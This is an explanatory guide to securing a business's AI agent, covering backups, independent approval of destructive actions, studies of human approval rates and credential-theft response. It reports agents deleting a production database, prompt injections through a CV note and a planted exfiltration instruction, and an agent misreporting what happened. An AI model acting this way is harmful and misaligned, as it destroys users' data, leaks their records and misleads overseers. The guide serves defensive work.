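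If Pellworth keeps only its last seven backups, an attacker can remove every good one without deleting anything, by corrupting the database and then triggering seven new backups. The NCSC therefore advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. It also warns that an attacker can make encrypted backups useless by deleting the encryption key.

Railway's guide to backing up Postgres recommends an off-site copy in case somebody deletes the volume or the whole project. Its example runs a nightly program that exports the database and uploads the file to a storage bucket. But the example puts that bucket in the same project and saves its access key in the project's settings, so a token that controls the project may reach the copy too. The guide also suggests letting the program delete old backups, which requires a key with permission to delete them.

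Pellworth could follow the guide's alternative and host the bucket with a different provider. The upload key should let the program add files but not delete or overwrite them, and the storage provider can remove old files on a schedule. The NCSC also recommends that backup credentials work only while a backup is running. None of these credentials should be on the agent's server.

Pellworth should then practise restoring a copy, which Grigorev had never done. The Railway guide recommends recording how long the restore took and how old the copy was.

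### Who answers the confirmation prompt

After losing his database, Crane called for destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't stop an agent, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can also find its name.

Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that an agent would answer yes to "Are you sure?", and that splitting the deletion into two requests would only make it send both. One described a more useful version, in which the first request changes nothing and returns a list of what the deletion would affect and a one-time code for carrying it out. Cursor's agent might have stopped if such a list had included a production database, or it might have sent the code anyway. A list can correct a mistaken agent, but it doesn't prevent a determined or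 manipulated one from continuing.

Approval is independent only if it requires something the agent doesn't have. Pellworth could require a manager to approve a deletion on a phone, using an account whose credentials are never used or stored on the agent's computer. The service that carries out the deletion must check for that approval itself, because if only the runtime checks, an agent with a key that works without the runtime can delete without approval.

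Email is a poor channel for Pellworth because its agent reads email. Stronger logins for staff don't help either if the agent has its own token. Releasebot's *Railway Release Notes* describes a setting that requires everyone in a workspace to use two-factor authentication but doesn't change how API tokens work.

### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful ones get through. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

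The testers might have been more careful with their own company's data than they were in a test environment. But that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the environment didn't change.

In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each command instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so a tired human reviewer after the classifier would have caught about 5% of what it missed. Anthropic, which sells the product, used the results to justify the new default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

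People outside the software industry also approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the ones that went beyond the tasks, and 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

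A second group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent asked about an action outside its tasks, they approved it 67% of the time.

Yan's third group complicates the case for simply reducing the number of prompts. A model handled eight routine actions for these participants, leaving them ten prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 46% of the out-of-task actions. Fatigue may not have mattered much with so few prompts in either case. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes, since participants may have wanted extras such as the $12 travel insurance.

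A compromised agent can mislead the person supervising it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic work with an agent they had manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the work and were quick to verify. Pellworth's approval message therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do.

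### Fewer and more specific approvals

Reviewers make better decisions when they can see what a request would do. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and both the recipient and the filename look fine.

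The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen. Each person decided on six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
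| Exact details, user's original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice records and would go to the auditor. Its improvement over the full-history screen is uncertain, because only 20 reviewers used each screen and the estimated difference ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. There is stronger evidence that adding details and history to a short description helps. Even so, reviewers using the best screen approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

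Ordinary approval prompts have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run setup.py doesn't show what the script will do.

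People seem more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected many of the plans over design rather than danger, but they had evidently read them.

Pellworth could require approval only for refunds above $500, payments to new recipients and permanent deletions. Suppose the agent issues 60 refunds a day, five of them above $500. If each review takes 33 seconds, a manager would spend about three minutes a day on the five large ones, compared with 33 minutes for all 60. The smaller refunds would still count towards the daily limit.

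For the cracked lens, the manager's phone might display: "Refund $640 on order 4471. The employee asked to refund the lens, which cost $160." The refund service should compile this message from the employee's request and the order record. If the agent changes the amount after the manager approves it, the service should require a new approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so Pellworth shouldn't treat ten approvals in a row as permanent permission.

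The $2,000 limit per refund should apply even to refunds a manager has approved. If a manager approves 24.2% of harmful requests and each decision is independent, an attacker who submits three has a 56% chance of getting at least one approved.

### The first hour after a suspected theft

Suppose an employee notices that somebody has used Pellworth's original cloud token from an unfamiliar address. The thief may already have the other four credentials, which were on the same server. Pausing the agent stops it from adding to the damage but does not stop a thief who uses the credentials directly.

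The wallet is the most urgent problem because nobody can cancel its key or reverse a transfer. Someone should immediately create a new wallet on a clean device and move the money there. If they use the compromised server, the thief may copy the new key too. If Pellworth had been using a signing service, it could have cut off the agent's access instead.

Meanwhile, a colleague should revoke the cloud token, payment key, node key and database password at the services that accept them, in any order and without waiting for replacements. Refunds and order lookups will stop working for a while, but that is less harmful than leaving a thief with working keys.

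Revoking a key doesn't cancel requests already made with it. The colleague should check the payment processor's dashboard for refunds and payouts that haven't gone out, cancel them, and ask the bank to recall any that have. The colleague should also find and cancel pending volume deletions, because the 48-hour delay began when the thief sent the request.

Changing an employee's password may leave a thief's access intact. An app with an OAuth token makes requests using that token, which the service issued after an earlier login, rather than the password. The service checks whether the token is still valid, so the token keeps working after a password change unless the service also revokes it.

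Google revokes only some OAuth tokens when a user changes their password. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) explains that the company had planned to revoke tokens more broadly, but limited the change to mail access to avoid disrupting its business customers. It also exempted apps from its business marketplace. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* still describes the rule as covering certain products, mainly mail, and notes that some open mail sessions can continue for up to about an hour. A thief whose token gives access to an employee's files instead of their mail may therefore keep that access after the password changes.

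Software can also fail to revoke tokens when it should. NocoDB, a program for building databases that look like spreadsheets, called a revocation function whenever a user changed or reset a password, but the function was empty. OSV's *CVE-2026-53926* (2026) reports that an attacker's token therefore stayed valid after the user believed they had locked the attacker out. NocoDB's developers fixed this in version 2026.05.1.

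Pellworth should therefore open each service's list of connected apps and revoke the tokens there. Not every service has had such a list. According to RevenueCat's *See and revoke OAuth tokens in Account Security*, account owners previously could not see the tokens granted to other apps after the first authorisation.

New credentials, unlike revocations, need a careful order. If the engineer saves a new payment key in the database while the thief can still read it, the thief gets the new key as well. The order follows the arrows in Pellworth's original graph:

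1. Secure the cloud account, remove any users or keys that nobody at Pellworth created, and build a clean server.
2. Create a new database credential.
3. Create a new payment key, because the database exposed the old one.
4. Create a new node key, which can happen at any point after the first step.

Before anyone deletes the old server, Pellworth should copy its disk to storage that the stolen credentials can't reach. It should also save the agent's conversations and tool calls, and each provider's access logs, since some of these logs may expire. After the Drift theft, companies used such logs to check which records were stolen. Pellworth can ask the agent what happened, but it should check the answer against the logs, because the agent may be wrong, as Replit's was.
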